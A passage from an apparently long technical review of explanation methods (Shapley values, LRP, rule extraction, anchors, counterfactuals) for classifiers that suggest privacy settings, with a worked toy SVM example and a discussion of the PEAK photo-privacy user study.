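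Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that LRP may give different attributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function with different internal units. A retrained privacy tool could make the same suggestion to every possible user as before and still give some users a new explanation. This cannot happen with integrated gradients, because gradients depend only on the function. A developer debugging a particular network may want to know how it computes its output internally, but a user choosing settings has little reason to care.

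Sarpong and Commey note that for networks with ReLU units and no added constants, the variant of LRP with the small constant in the denominator gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. But most real networks have added constants, including the small insurance network from the first section if its layers are standard.

### Exact Shapley values for support vector machines

An SVM's score is a sum over support vectors, and this structure can make it unnecessary to search through every coalition. *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models* (Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath, 2023) presents a method called SVERAD that does this for radial basis function kernels when every input is 0 or 1. With such inputs, the squared distance between a case and a support vector is the number of features on which they differ. Many coalitions therefore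 have the same similarity to the support vector, and the method can count them instead of running the model on each. It finds the Shapley values for one support vector at a time, multiplies them by that vector's weight and class, and adds the results. The computing time grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially.

On 20 random cases with 15 features, SVERAD matched an exhaustive calculation to within rounding error, while KernelSHAP's values had an average correlation of 0.72 with the exact ones. KernelSHAP and SVERAD agreed less on real data. Mastropietro and colleagues trained an SVM to distinguish 287 compounds that bind to a certain receptor from 287 random compounds, each described by 5,487 binary features. The SVM was 93 per cent accurate. Across its predictions, the median correlation between KernelSHAP and SVERAD was 0.12. The average correlation was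 0.36 when they applied both methods to just the kernel similarity between pairs of compounds, without the rest of the SVM.

Mastropietro and colleagues conclude that KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values badly for this kind of SVM, but KernelSHAP and SVERAD may be calculating different things. KernelSHAP filled in absent features from 100 training compounds, whereas SVERAD leaves them out of the distance and sets the similarity to 0 when no features are present. Results for a random forest that the team trained on the same compounds support this second explanation. KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.994 with an exact method that also filled in absent features from training data. If sampling error were the only problem with the SVM, it would probably have lowered the correlation for the random forest too.

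The value of the empty coalition determines whether features shared by the case and a support vector get any credit. SVERAD sets this similarity to 0, so a shared feature raises it to 1 if it joins first and adds nothing if it joins later. If the empty coalition had a similarity of 1, as a distance of zero would normally give, a shared feature would never add anything.

Mohammadi and colleagues make that other choice in their method, PKeX-Shapley, which also works for inputs that are not binary. The radial basis function kernel is a product with one factor per input:

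exp(−g‖x − s‖²) = exp(−g(x₁ − s₁)²) × exp(−g(x₂ − s₂)²) × …

To remove an input, PKeX-Shapley replaces its factor with 1 and leaves the other factors unchanged, so it needs no baseline person or background data. To find an input's contribution to a coalition, the method subtracts 1 from the input's factor and multiplies the result by the product of the factors already in the coalition. It groups these products by coalition size, builds them up one input at a time and reuses the intermediate results for every input. The time to compute all the Shapley values grows in proportion to d²n, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of support vectors.

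In a test with 50 inputs, PKeX-Shapley took slightly more than two seconds per explanation, compared with roughly 30 seconds for sampling methods limited to 500 coalitions. Mohammadi and colleagues also created three artificial datasets in which only 17 of the 50 inputs affected the outcome, and checked how many of those 17 each method ranked at the top. PKeX-Shapley did as well as its rivals or better on all three, and several rivals got worse as the relationship between inputs and outcome became more complex. This is good evidence that the method finds the inputs that matter, but weaker evidence that it gets the exact size of each contribution right.

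The removal rule has no parameters, but it is still a choice. Removing an answer sets its factor to 1, which means a perfect match. Removing the location answer therefore treats the user as if they agreed about location with every support vector at once, including people who disagree with each other. No real person could do that, and it is hard to describe to a user.

### Rewriting a support vector machine as a network

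Slopes have a particular weakness in SVMs. A close match to a support vector is the strongest possible reason for a suggestion, but the slope there is near zero because similarity peaks at an exact match. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, avoid this problem by rewriting the SVM as a neural network that always gives the same class as the SVM, and then applying LRP to the network.

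The first of the network's three layers has one unit for every pair of support vectors from opposite classes. Each unit computes a weighted sum that shows which of the two support vectors the case is closer to. The second layer takes a smoothed maximum over the support vectors of the positive class, and the third takes a smoothed minimum over those of the negative class. The output has the same sign as the SVM's score everywhere but does not level off near the support vectors.

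For the toy SVM this is easy to work out if the small constant of −0.1 is left aside. There is only one pair of support vectors, so the network reduces to a single unit:

g(x) = 2(x₁ − 0.5) + 2(x₂ − 0.5)

For the user at (1, 0.5), the output is 1. If the reference point is the midpoint between the two support vectors, the cookies answer contributes all of that output. The location answer contributes nothing because it is exactly halfway between the answers of the person who shares and the person who refuses. This explanation is easy to put into words. In a real SVM, the method has to blend many pairs of support vectors, and one of its settings controls where the reference points lie.

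Bley and colleagues compared their method with five others on SVMs for 11 datasets. They removed inputs in order of their attributed importance, replaced them with plausible values, and recorded how soon the predicted class changed. The score runs from −1 to 1, and lower is better. Their method came first or second on 8 of the 11 datasets. It led by the most on strongly curved models, such as one for breast ultrasound images, where it scored 0.040 and the next best method scored 0.185. On a nearly linear SVM for breast cancer data, its score of 0.503 was practically the same as the 0.505 of four other methods. Replacing the SVM with the network improved the scores even with a simple gradient method, and the LRP rules improved them further.

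The method needs only about as much computation as two runs of the SVM, far less than Shapley sampling or integrated gradients. Both of those might have scored better with more computation, since Shapley sampling used only 10 random orders and integrated gradients only 10 steps, half the minimum that Sundararajan and colleagues mention. Even so, Shapley sampling did better than the network method on some datasets, including one of car ratings (0.023 against 0.058). With five privacy questions, exact Shapley values take little computation, so speed is not a strong reason to choose the network method. A better reason is that it explains the boundary between "allow" and "don't allow", which the user sees, rather than the height of a score that the user never sees.

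### The toy suggestion under different attributions

For the user at (1, 0.5), the toy SVM suggests "allow" with a score of 0.392. Take as the baseline a person at (0, 0), who would share neither cookies nor location. Exact Shapley values require the score for each of the four coalitions:

| Answers taken from the user | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | −0.965 |
| Cookies only | (1, 0) | −0.100 |
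| Location only | (0, 0.5) | −0.592 |
| Both | (1, 0.5) | 0.392 |

Adding the cookies answer first raises the score by 0.865, and adding the location answer then raises it by another 0.492. In the opposite order, location adds 0.372 and cookies add 0.985. The averages are 0.925 for cookies and 0.432 for location. They sum to 1.357, the difference between the user's score and the baseline's.

The Shapley value splits the interaction between the two answers equally. Changed separately, the answers add 0.865 and 0.372, or 1.237 in total. Changing both adds 1.357, so the interaction contributes 0.120, and each answer gets 0.060 of it. Integrated gradients from the same baseline divide the 1.357 slightly differently, with 0.905 for cookies and 0.452 for location.

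The local slopes come from differentiating the score. Write p for the similarity to the person who shares (0.779) and q for the similarity to the person who refuses (0.287). The slope for each answer is then

∂f/∂xᵢ = 2(1 − xᵢ)p + 2xᵢq

For cookies, xᵢ is 1, so the first term is zero and the slope is 2 × 0.287 ≈ 0.573. For location, xᵢ is 0.5 and the slope is 0.779 + 0.287 ≈ 1.065, so location now ranks first. The first term is zero for cookies because the user's answer already matches that of the person who shares. Changing the cookies answer can't increase the user's similarity to that person, and a small change barely reduces it.

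| Procedure | Cookies | Location | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.925 | 0.432 | Shares of the difference from someone who would share neither |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.905 | 0.452 | Shares of the same difference, along a straight line |
| Local slopes | 0.573 | 1.065 | Rate of change of the score for a small change in one answer |
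| PKeX-Shapley | 0.562 | −0.070 | Shares of the score before the constant, when a missing answer counts as a perfect match |

The Shapley values and the slopes measure different things. A tool could express the Shapley result as "Compared with someone who would share neither, your cookies answer did most to produce this suggestion." It could express the slopes as "A slight change to your location answer would affect this suggestion more than a slight change to your cookies answer." Both sentences are true, but they would contradict each other if the tool shortened them to "most important answer: cookies" and "most important answer: location".

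Whether the Shapley values or the slopes are more helpful depends on what might be wrong with the user's answers. For the user whose browser deletes all cookies every evening, the answer about cookies is misleading. The Shapley values point to that answer, while the slopes point to the one about location. A user who answered both questions sincerely but was unsure of the exact ratings would learn more from the slopes, which show where a small change in a rating would most affect the model's output.

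However, slopes are a poor guide to larger changes. If the user lowered the cookies answer from 1 to 0.5, the slope predicts that the score would fall by 0.287 and stay positive. The score actually falls by 0.492, which changes the suggestion to "don't allow". People answer privacy questions in steps, such as a rating from 1 to 6, so they cannot make the infinitely small changes that a slope describes.

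The PKeX-Shapley result is the hardest to put into words. It gives the location answer a small negative contribution, although raising location from 0 to 0.5 increases the score whatever the cookies answer is. The user's location answer is equally far from both support vectors, so it favours neither side. But it matches neither exactly, so it multiplies both similarities by 0.779, which reduces the lead that the cookies answer gave "allow" from 0.632 to 0.492. A user who read "your location answer counted against sharing" might reasonably conclude that a lower answer would have made "allow" more likely, but an answer of 0 would have reversed the suggestion.

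## How do rules and counterfactuals explain the same decision?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, and the toy example shows how easily a short sentence about those numbers can mislead. Rules and counterfactuals are already sentences. A rule states conditions under which the model gives a certain output, such as "if your cookies answer is at least 0.75 and your location answer is at least 0.5, the tool suggests 'allow'". It shows users how far their answers could change without affecting the suggestion, while a counterfactual shows how far the answers would have to change to reverse it.

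### A tree fitted to the model's outputs

The simplest way to get rules out of a black box is to train a second model, called a surrogate, on its outputs. A developer takes the training cases, replaces the settings people chose with the settings the black box predicts, and fits a decision tree or a set of rules to the relabelled data. The procedure works for both neural networks and SVMs.

Two people with identical answers may have chosen different settings, and no tree can predict both choices correctly. Relabelling also removes this conflict, because the black box gives both people the same output. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Martens, Huysmans and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with an artificial dataset in which two classes overlap heavily. An SVM classifies 90 per cent of the cases correctly, and once its outputs replace the original labels, the classes no longer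 overlap. The SVM can also label invented cases, so the developer can give the tree as much data as they want.

The toy SVM shows what a tree can and can't imitate. If people answer in steps of 0.25, there are 25 possible users. The SVM suggests "allow" for 10 of them, exactly those whose two answers add up to more than 1. This boundary runs diagonally, whereas each question in an ordinary tree concerns a single answer, so the tree has to approximate a diagonal with a staircase. The rule "allow if the cookies answer is above 0.5", which matched the SVM on everyone who gave the same answer twice, has a fidelity of 76 per cent on all 25 users. The best that a tree can do with two questions per user is 88 per cent, for example with these rules:

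- If the cookies answer is above 0.5, allow unless the location answer is 0.
- If the cookies answer is 0.5 or lower, allow only if the location answer is 1.

These rules are right about the user at (1, 0.5) but wrong about three others, including someone at (0.5, 0.75).

### TREPAN: asking the network for more cases

A deeper tree would follow the diagonal more closely. But every question splits the data, so the questions near the bottom of a deep tree depend on very few cases. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, solved this problem by inventing more cases wherever the tree needed them. Their algorithm, TREPAN, works as follows:

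1. Run the network on the training cases and use its outputs as labels.
2. Find the leaf of the tree where another question could help most. The measure is the share of cases that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. Invent cases that satisfy all the conditions on the way to that leaf, and run the network on them. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases, real or invented, for each new question.
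4. Choose the question that best separates the network's outputs, then try to improve it by adding conditions.
5. Stop splitting a leaf when nearly all cases there almost certainly get the same output, and stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit (15 questions in their tests).

TREPAN's questions can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?", which suits models that add up evidence. For the toy SVM, take four conditions on cookies (at least 0.25, at least 0.5, at least 0.75, and 1) and the same four on location. The SVM suggests "allow" exactly when at least five of the eight are true. One such question matches the SVM on all 25 users, though TREPAN's step-by-step search might not find it. A user would also much prefer the equivalent rule "your two answers add up to more than 1", but TREPAN does not use rules of that form.

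On four datasets, TREPAN's trees had between 9 and 12 questions on average. They predicted the true classes better than trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. For heart disease, their accuracy was 81.8 per cent, compared with 71.0 per cent for the standard trees. The difference was statistically significant on three of the datasets. Copying the network worked better than learning directly from the data because the network had smoothed out noise and could label extra cases.

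TREPAN generates each answer separately, based on how common it is. This is a weakness for privacy data because privacy answers are related. Many of the generated people would have combinations of preferences that hardly anyone has, and the tree would use questions to classify them. Martens and colleagues describe a refinement that re-estimates the distributions at each point in the tree, using only the training cases that reach it. This captures some of the relationships, but each estimate is based on less data.

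### Rules from support vector machines

With an SVM, extra cases are most useful near the support vectors, which tend to lie close to the boundary between the classes, where a tree most easily goes wrong. (The toy SVM is unusual in this respect, because its only two support vectors are at opposite corners.) Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) used this in a method called ALBA, short for active learning-based approach, which generates artificial cases near the support vectors, labels them with the SVM and passes them to an ordinary rule learner. On several public datasets, this made the rules more accurate and easier to understand. *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (2015) extends the idea to any black box by placing the artificial cases around training cases for which the model's score shows low confidence. In tests with neural networks, SVMs and random forests on 25 datasets,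 the method did significantly better than traditional rule learners on accuracy and fidelity.

Credit scoring motivated much of this work, because regulators expect banks to use models that people can understand. *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* (2007) compared several extraction techniques, including TREPAN, on credit, medical and other data, and found that the rules lost only a small percentage of the SVM's performance. The 2008 overview by Martens and colleagues gives a complete example for German loan applicants, with five rules that reject applicants and a default that accepts everyone else. The first rule rejects people who have an overdrawn current account and rent their home.

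The fourth rule rejects applicants whose credit history is "none taken/all paid back duly". Martens and colleagues point out that it is counterintuitive to reject someone for having repaid every loan. The category also includes people who have never borrowed, which may be part of the reason, but we can't tell from the rule alone whether the problem lies in the data, the SVM or the rule learner. Martens and colleagues don't give a fidelity for this rule set, so it's also unclear how closely it follows the SVM. A privacy tool could produce a similarly odd rule that suggests more sharing to people who are less willing to share. A developer can test for this by lowering the answers about willingness to share, one at a time, and checking that the suggestion never moves towards more sharing. If the black box passes the test and the surrogate fails, the surrogate has introduced the error.

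### A current method and its rule counts

In *Fidex*, Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2024) build the SVM as a network whose first layer rounds each input to one of a fixed number of steps. The output can change only where an input moves from one step to the next, and knowing these places in advance makes a rule easy to find. To explain a case, Fidex begins with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the threshold that most increases the rule's fidelity. By default, it stops when the SVM gives the same output for every training case that the rule covers, or after ten rounds. A companion algorithm, FidexGlo, generates a rule for every training case, then keeps rules, starting with those that cover the most cases, until every training case has at least one.

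A developer can't apply this to an ordinary SVM without rebuilding it in the rounded form. Rounding should lose little information from privacy answers, because ratings from 1 to 6 already come in steps.

The following table shows results for TREPAN on neural networks and for FidexGlo on SVMs with a radial basis function kernel. All percentages are for cases held back from training.

| Method | Dataset | Accuracy of black box | Accuracy of surrogate | Fidelity | Average size |
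|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 questions |
| TREPAN | DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 questions |
| TREPAN | Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 questions |
| TREPAN | Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 questions |
| FidexGlo | Breast cancer | 97.1% | 97.0% | 99.6% | 15.0 rules |
| FidexGlo | Heart disease | 82.3% | 81.3% | 96.0% | 32.3 rules |
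| FidexGlo | Ionosphere radar | 94.5% | 93.5% | 97.6% | 26.2 rules |
| FidexGlo | Spam | 94.4% | 94.3% | 99.1% | 247.7 rules |

The tree for DNA promoters agreed with the true classes more often than with the network it was supposed to explain, so it is a decent classifier but a rather poor explanation. FidexGlo has higher fidelity, and its rules are short, with two or three conditions on average, but it produces many of them. For the heart disease data, it produced 32 rules for a model trained on fewer than 250 patients.

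The number of rules matters because people struggle with large rule sets. Martens and colleagues summarise an experiment in which participants answered questions about a model faster and more accurately with decision tables than with trees or written rules. In every format, however, they gave far fewer correct answers about the larger models. A tool with 75 SVMs and 30 rules for each would have 2,250 rules, but a user who wants to check one suggestion needs only one rule that applies to it. Even at a fidelity of 96 per cent, the rules would contradict about 3 of a user's 75 suggestions, and the rules and the SVMs may reach the other 72 in different ways.

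### Anchors: one rule with stated limits

The team that introduced LIME later developed a procedure that gives such a rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, were concerned that people can't tell how far a local weighted sum applies. An *anchor* is a rule that holds for the case at hand and nearly guarantees the model's output, whatever the other inputs are. Two numbers describe it:

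precision(A) = the share of cases satisfying rule A for which the model gives the same output as for x

coverage(A) = the share of all cases that satisfy rule A

In both definitions, "cases" means altered copies of x drawn from a chosen distribution. For tabular data, the procedure keeps the inputs named in the rule and takes the rest from real records. It looks for the rule with the highest coverage among rules with precision of at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Calculating precision exactly takes too much computation, so the procedure estimates it from samples and requires a high probability (95 per cent in their experiments) that the true value reaches τ.

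The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. In each round, it tries every condition that is true of the case and keeps the ten most precise candidates for the next round. To save computation, it draws most samples for candidates whose ranking is still in doubt. The search always finds a rule, because a rule that lists every input covers only the case itself and therefore always qualifies.

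Suppose all 25 combinations of answers are equally common. The rule "cookies answer is 1" applies to the toy user at (1, 0.5). It covers 5 combinations, and the SVM suggests "allow" for 4 of them, so the rule's precision is 80 per cent, which is too low. If conditions can be ranges, the widest rule that is precise enough is "cookies at least 0.75 and location at least 0.5", which has 100 per cent precision and covers 24 per cent of users. A tool could display this message: "The tool suggests 'allow' to everyone whose willingness to share is at least 0.75 for cookies and 0.5 for location. About a quarter of users meet both conditions."

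With real users the result could be different. If only 4 per cent of people who answer 1 on cookies answer 0 on location, the rule "cookies answer is 1" has a precision of 96 per cent and qualifies. The user may conclude that location is irrelevant, although an answer of 0 on location would have reversed the suggestion. The problem is worse for settings where the tool suggests "don't allow" to almost everyone. Nearly any condition then predicts that suggestion with 95 per cent precision, and the rule may name an answer that has no effect. A tool should therefore also show how often the model gives the same output to people in general.

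In tests on income, re-arrest and loan data with three types of model, Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors gave the right output for 93 to 99.7 per cent of the new cases they covered. LIME's weighted sums, applied to all new cases regardless of distance, were right for 66 to 81 per cent. Anchors achieve this precision by covering fewer cases. On average, an anchor for a neural network covered 17 per cent of the loan cases but only 1 per cent of the re-arrest cases.

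Anchors are least informative near the model's boundary. In one example, a model gives a man a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needs nine conditions, including his age, race, marital status and occupation. A user learns little from such a rule except that almost any change could alter the prediction. In a privacy tool, suggestions close to the boundary are likely to be among the least certain, so users have most reason to check them. A counterfactual works better for these suggestions because it can be a small change to a single answer.

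### Searching for a counterfactual

The idea behind counterfactuals is older than the name. Martens and colleagues describe it in 2008 as "inverse classification", which means finding the smallest change that would move a case into a preferred class, and suggest that a bank could use it to tell rejected customers what to change. Wachter and colleagues turned it into a general search that works for any model with a smooth score. Their search reverses training by fixing the parameters and adjusting the data:

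x* = argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the original case, x′ is a changed one, f is the model's score, and y′ is the target score for x′. The first term penalizes missing that target. The second term, d, measures the distance between x′ and x, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In practice, a program solves the problem with a small λ, then solves it again with larger values until the score is close enough to the target.

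The toy user's score is 0.392, and the target is the boundary, 0. Let d be the sum of the changes to the two answers. With λ = 1, the penalty is so weak that the best solution changes nothing. With λ = 10, the search lowers the location answer from 0.5 to 0.18, where the score is 0.05 and the suggestion is still "allow". With λ = 100, the location answer falls to 0.13, and as λ grows further, the answer approaches 0.122, where the score is 0.

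The search approaches the boundary without crossing it, so a program should aim slightly past the boundary and then run the model on the result to confirm that the decision changes. In a diabetes example by Wachter and colleagues, the target is a risk of 0.5, and the printed counterfactuals have a risk of 0.51. A counterfactual that passes this check is exactly true of the model, which an extracted rule or a fitted weighted sum often isn't.

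### What counts as a small change

The choice of distance d determines which of many possible counterfactuals the search returns. If d is the sum of squared changes, the search tends to return several small changes rather than one large one. For the toy user, it would lower cookies to about 0.81 and location to about 0.28. If d is the sum of absolute changes, it lowers location alone. A counterfactual that changes few inputs is called *sparse* and is much easier to put into a sentence.

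Wachter and colleagues recommend absolute changes, each divided by a measure of how much people vary on that input:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − xₖ′| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a person's value for input k and the median value. A change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. If more than half of all people give the same answer to a privacy question, such as "strongly disagree", its MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. A tool therefore needs a minimum value for MAD or a different scale.

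Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, admission test score and race. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 48, they asked what would have produced an average prediction. When distance was measured by unscaled squared changes, the counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the test score fell to 32.4.

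The counterfactual with the impossible grade lacks *plausibility*. One remedy is to keep every input within the range of the training data. Another is to restrict an input to its allowed values, as Wachter and colleagues did for race after their search returned values like 0.3 and −0.4. Both remedies still allow unlikely combinations of values. The problem is most severe for image models, where a change too small to see can alter the output, and Wachter and colleagues did not yet consider counterfactuals reliable for these models. A predictor that takes five ratings has a much smaller input space, and a person could actually give any combination of ratings in it.

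A single counterfactual may also be unhelpful because it changes the wrong input. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest showing several diverse ones. Their search starts from random points and often ends at different counterfactuals, each of which can serve as a separate explanation.

A privacy tool may not need a clever search to find counterfactuals. Five answers on a six-point scale allow 7,776 combinations, or 243 if the tool merges the ratings into low, medium and high. A program can run the model on all of them and list every smallest change that alters a suggestion. Checking every combination ensures that the program doesn't miss a closer counterfactual, and it also works for models without a smooth score.

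### Inputs that a person cannot change

In the law school example, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white and raised their test scores. Changing race is useless as advice, and a search can avoid suggesting it by holding race fixed. But the suggestion is also evidence that the network treats people differently by race, which holding race fixed would hide. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

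If a privacy tool uses age as an input, a counterfactual might show that it would have suggested "don't allow" to a younger person with the same answers. A lender would usually leave out a counterfactual like this because applicants can't change their age. In a privacy tool, it could be the most useful one to show, because the user learns that the suggestion depends on their age group as well as their own answers and so has a good reason to check it.

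### The toy suggestion as two sentences

Changing one answer at a time gives two counterfactuals for the user at (1, 0.5):

- "The tool suggests 'allow'. If your location answer had been 0.12 or lower instead of 0.5, and your cookies answer had stayed the same, it would have suggested 'don't allow'."
- "The tool suggests 'allow'. If your cookies answer had been 0.58 or lower instead of 1, and your location answer had stayed the same, it would have suggested 'don't allow'."

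The search found only a single point in each case, but "or lower" also covers the answers below it. The wording is still correct here because the score keeps falling as either answer falls. With a more complicated model, a tool would have to check the lower answers before using this wording.

Location must change by 0.38 to reach the boundary and cookies by 0.42, so location is slightly closer. The local slopes also rank location first, but estimating from them would give a change of 0.68 for cookies.

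The small difference between location and cookies disappears when people answer on a scale with steps of 0.25. The suggestion then changes if the user lowers location by two steps, lowers cookies by two steps, or lowers each by one. These changes are equally large, so a tool that shows only the first makes the suggestion seem to depend on location, when the choice was arbitrary. On this scale, the first sentence could become "If you had said you would never share your location, the tool would have suggested 'don't allow'", which is easier to read than a threshold of 0.12.

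### What "change your answer" means for a preference

The counterfactual about location shows how sensitive the suggestion is to one answer. Unlike a counterfactual for a refused borrower, it isn't advice, because "don't allow" is better than "allow" only if the user prefers it.

That helps users who are unsure of their answer. Someone who hesitated between "somewhat willing" and "never" learns that this choice decided the outcome, while a user who would never have gone below 0.4 learns that the decision about location was not close. The user whose browser deletes cookies every evening benefits most from the second sentence. If their true attitude to tracking is below 0.58, the suggestion is based on a misunderstanding.

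Wachter and colleagues make a similar point in defending counterfactuals that change one input and hold the others fixed. They argue that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data, and that a mistake in one entry doesn't imply mistakes elsewhere. This is their reply to the possible objection that in real life a change in one variable usually brings changes in others. The argument fits a privacy tool better than a loan, because a user who misread the cookies question has no reason to revise their location answer as well.

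The wording still needs care because "if you had answered 0.12" can sound like an instruction. A user who wants "don't allow" might change their location answer to one they don't believe. That would fix one setting, but the predictions for all the others would then rely on a false answer. A tool can reduce this risk by offering two actions next to the counterfactual, one to correct a wrong answer and one to override only this setting. It can also show how many other suggestions a corrected answer would change.

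Unlike feature attributions, counterfactuals also change if the provider raises the toy SVM's constant from −0.1 to 0.1 to get more data. The cookies answer would have to fall to about 0.42 instead of 0.58 to get "don't allow". For location, the tool would have to report that no answer, not even "never", would have led to "don't allow", which a user could find suspicious without seeing the original model.

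## What have user studies of explained privacy decisions found?

An explanation can be true of the model and still not help the person who reads it, so researchers need to test explanations with people. Few have done so for privacy decisions, and their studies mostly concern photos and privacy policies, not questionnaires about settings. Participants usually liked the explanations, but the researchers didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone reject a bad suggestion. None of the studies reviewed here gave users a post hoc explanation of an SVM or a neural network that predicts their privacy settings. The closest is a study of PEAK, a photo assistant that turns Shapley values into short texts.

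### How PEAK explains a photo

*PEAK* (Ayci, Özgür and colleagues, 2023) presents an assistant that labels a photo as private or public, to make people less likely to post a private photo by accident. Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, first attaches 20 keywords to the photo, such as "tree" or "baby". The assistant then scores how strongly the photo relates to each of 20 topics, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) predicts the label from these scores.

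The topics come from a method called non-negative matrix factorisation. It starts from a table X with one row per photo and one column per tag, in which rarer tags get larger numbers. It then looks for two smaller tables, W and H, that have no negative entries and minimise

‖X − W × H‖

Each row of W shows how strongly one photo belongs to each topic, and each row of H shows how strongly one topic is tied to each tag. Ayci and colleagues chose 20 topics over 10 because, with 20, the tags within a topic were closer in meaning and the topics overlapped less. They named the topics by hand. "Nature", for example, includes the tags "tree", "park" and "wood".

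They trained the forest on 27,000 photos from the website Flickr and tested it on another 5,000. It labelled 88 per cent of the test photos correctly. The photos were split roughly evenly between private and public, so a program that always gave the same label would have been right about half the time.

To explain a label, PEAK computes each topic's contribution with TreeExplainer, a fast method for calculating Shapley values from decision trees. Showing 20 numbers to a user would be confusing, so PEAK keeps only the topics that the photo relates to and converts each contribution into a share of their total, ignoring signs. It then picks one of four types of explanation:

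- *Dominant*: one topic has a share above 0.7. The text names only that topic.
- *Opposing*: at least one topic on each side has a share of 0.2 or more. The text says that the photo relates to one topic, which signals "private", but also to another, which made the label "public" (or the reverse).
- *Collaborative*: the topics on one side have a combined share of at least 0.8. The text names the top three.
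- *Weak*: none of these conditions holds. The text names the three largest topics, in the same wording as for the opposing type.

The user sees the text and a circle for each topic. Each circle contains the tags that link that topic to the photo. About 62 per cent of the training photos were of the collaborative type.

Reducing 20 numbers to one sentence leaves a lot out. *Towards Trustworthy Personal Assistants for Privacy* (Aycı, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the same assistant, gives an example in which the forest's probability for a label rises from 0.5 to 0.875. The photo relates to only three topics, which contribute 0.09, 0.03 and 0.02, or 0.14 of the 0.375 increase. The other 0.235 comes from topics unrelated to the photo. In effect, the forest gave the label mostly because of what the photo did not show. PEAK omits this part of the explanation on the grounds that end users would find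 it hard to understand. Its rules class the three remaining topics as a collaborative explanation, so a user would read that the photo got its label because of them.

A tool with five questions would avoid this problem because every user answers all five. Its designers would still face the same choice between a short explanation and a complete one, and a user who sees only the short one can't judge what is missing.

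PEAK's explanations also don't cover why Clarifai's neural network chose its tags. If the network mistook a doll for a baby, PEAK could still correctly report that the forest relied on the topic "Child". The user would see the tag "baby" and might spot the mistake, but would not learn what caused it.

Ayci and colleagues describe PEAK as suitable for any model. This is true of its topics and texts, but TreeExplainer works only on tree-based models. To explain an SVM with 20 topics as inputs, a developer would have to replace TreeExplainer with a sampling method such as KernelSHAP or with one of the exact methods for SVMs.

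### How participants rated PEAK

In the online study, 57 people each saw 16 photos with explanations, in random order. Two of the explanations were deliberately irrelevant, to check whether people were paying attention. Twelve failed this check, and Ayci and colleagues analysed the answers of the other 45. For each photo, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the explanation had sufficient detail, that it was satisfying, and that it let them understand why the photo had been identified as private or public.

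The average ratings were 3.88 for detail, 3.62 for satisfaction and 3.80 for understanding, which are decent scores a little below "somewhat agree". Ratings for understanding varied the most. More than 40 per cent were "strongly agree", but "strongly disagree" was also more common than for the other two statements.

Understanding ratings fell to 3.47 for opposing explanations, and satisfaction ratings fell to 3.27 for weak ones. People who found the opposing explanations less convincing may have been right to doubt the model, because this is where it was least reliable. Among the training photos, the forest was right about only 56 per cent of private photos of the opposing type, compared with 93 per cent of those of the collaborative type. The study can't confirm that participants doubted these labels, because they rated whether they understood the label, not whether they believed it. A tool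 could also tell users directly that labels of this kind are often wrong, which PEAK's text does not do.

Participants rated explanations of private photos lower than those of public ones. When asked whether the explanation was understandable, they chose "strongly agree" in more than half of the answers for public photos but in only about 30 per cent for private photos. Ayci and colleagues suggest that privacy is subjective and therefore harder to explain. The wording may be another reason, since "This photo is related to the topic Child" gives the subject of the photo but not the harm that could result if strangers saw it. A public photo has no such harm to explain. If this is right, PEAK's explanations are weakest for the photos where a warning is most important.

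Aycı also notes that the study used only eight private photos and that the labels came from outside annotators, who may have missed things the owner would consider sensitive. For instance, an annotator might call a photo of a room public while its owner sees personal belongings in it. Very private photos were missing, since people rarely post them. The participants were also mostly young and well educated, with 40 of the 45 under 35 and 34 holding a university degree.

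### What the PEAK study could not test

Every participant saw explanations, so we don't know how people would have rated the labels alone. Some labels need no explanation. For example, most people can guess why a program would label a photo of a forest "public", and they might have rated their understanding highly without any text.

The study also did not measure whether sharing decisions improved. The photos belonged to strangers, and participants did not have to choose whether to post any of them. A person may understand that the forest classified a photo as private because it shows a child and still not know whether to share it with their relatives.

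Twelve people, about a fifth of the sample, failed the attention check and did not properly spot explanations unrelated to the photo. Surveys normally exclude such people, since some were probably just clicking through. But some users of a privacy tool also click through, and we can learn little about them from an average over the 45 people who passed.

Ayci and colleagues did find a practical use for the four types, though they did not test it with users. They combined PEAK with PURE, another of their assistants, which labels a photo only when it is fairly certain and otherwise leaves the decision to the user. With one setting, PURE left 34 per cent of test photos to the user. The researchers then let PEAK decide any of these photos that it labelled private with a dominant or collaborative explanation, the two cases in which it had been both accurate and consistent on the training photos.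 The share left to users dropped to 23 per cent, while accuracy on the photos that the assistants decided fell only from 96.3 to 95.9 per cent. This would save people work, and the mistakes it adds are cautious, because PEAK only takes over decisions to keep a photo private. However, the researchers counted decisions and did not measure how tired or careful real users were.

### An agent that explains compromises

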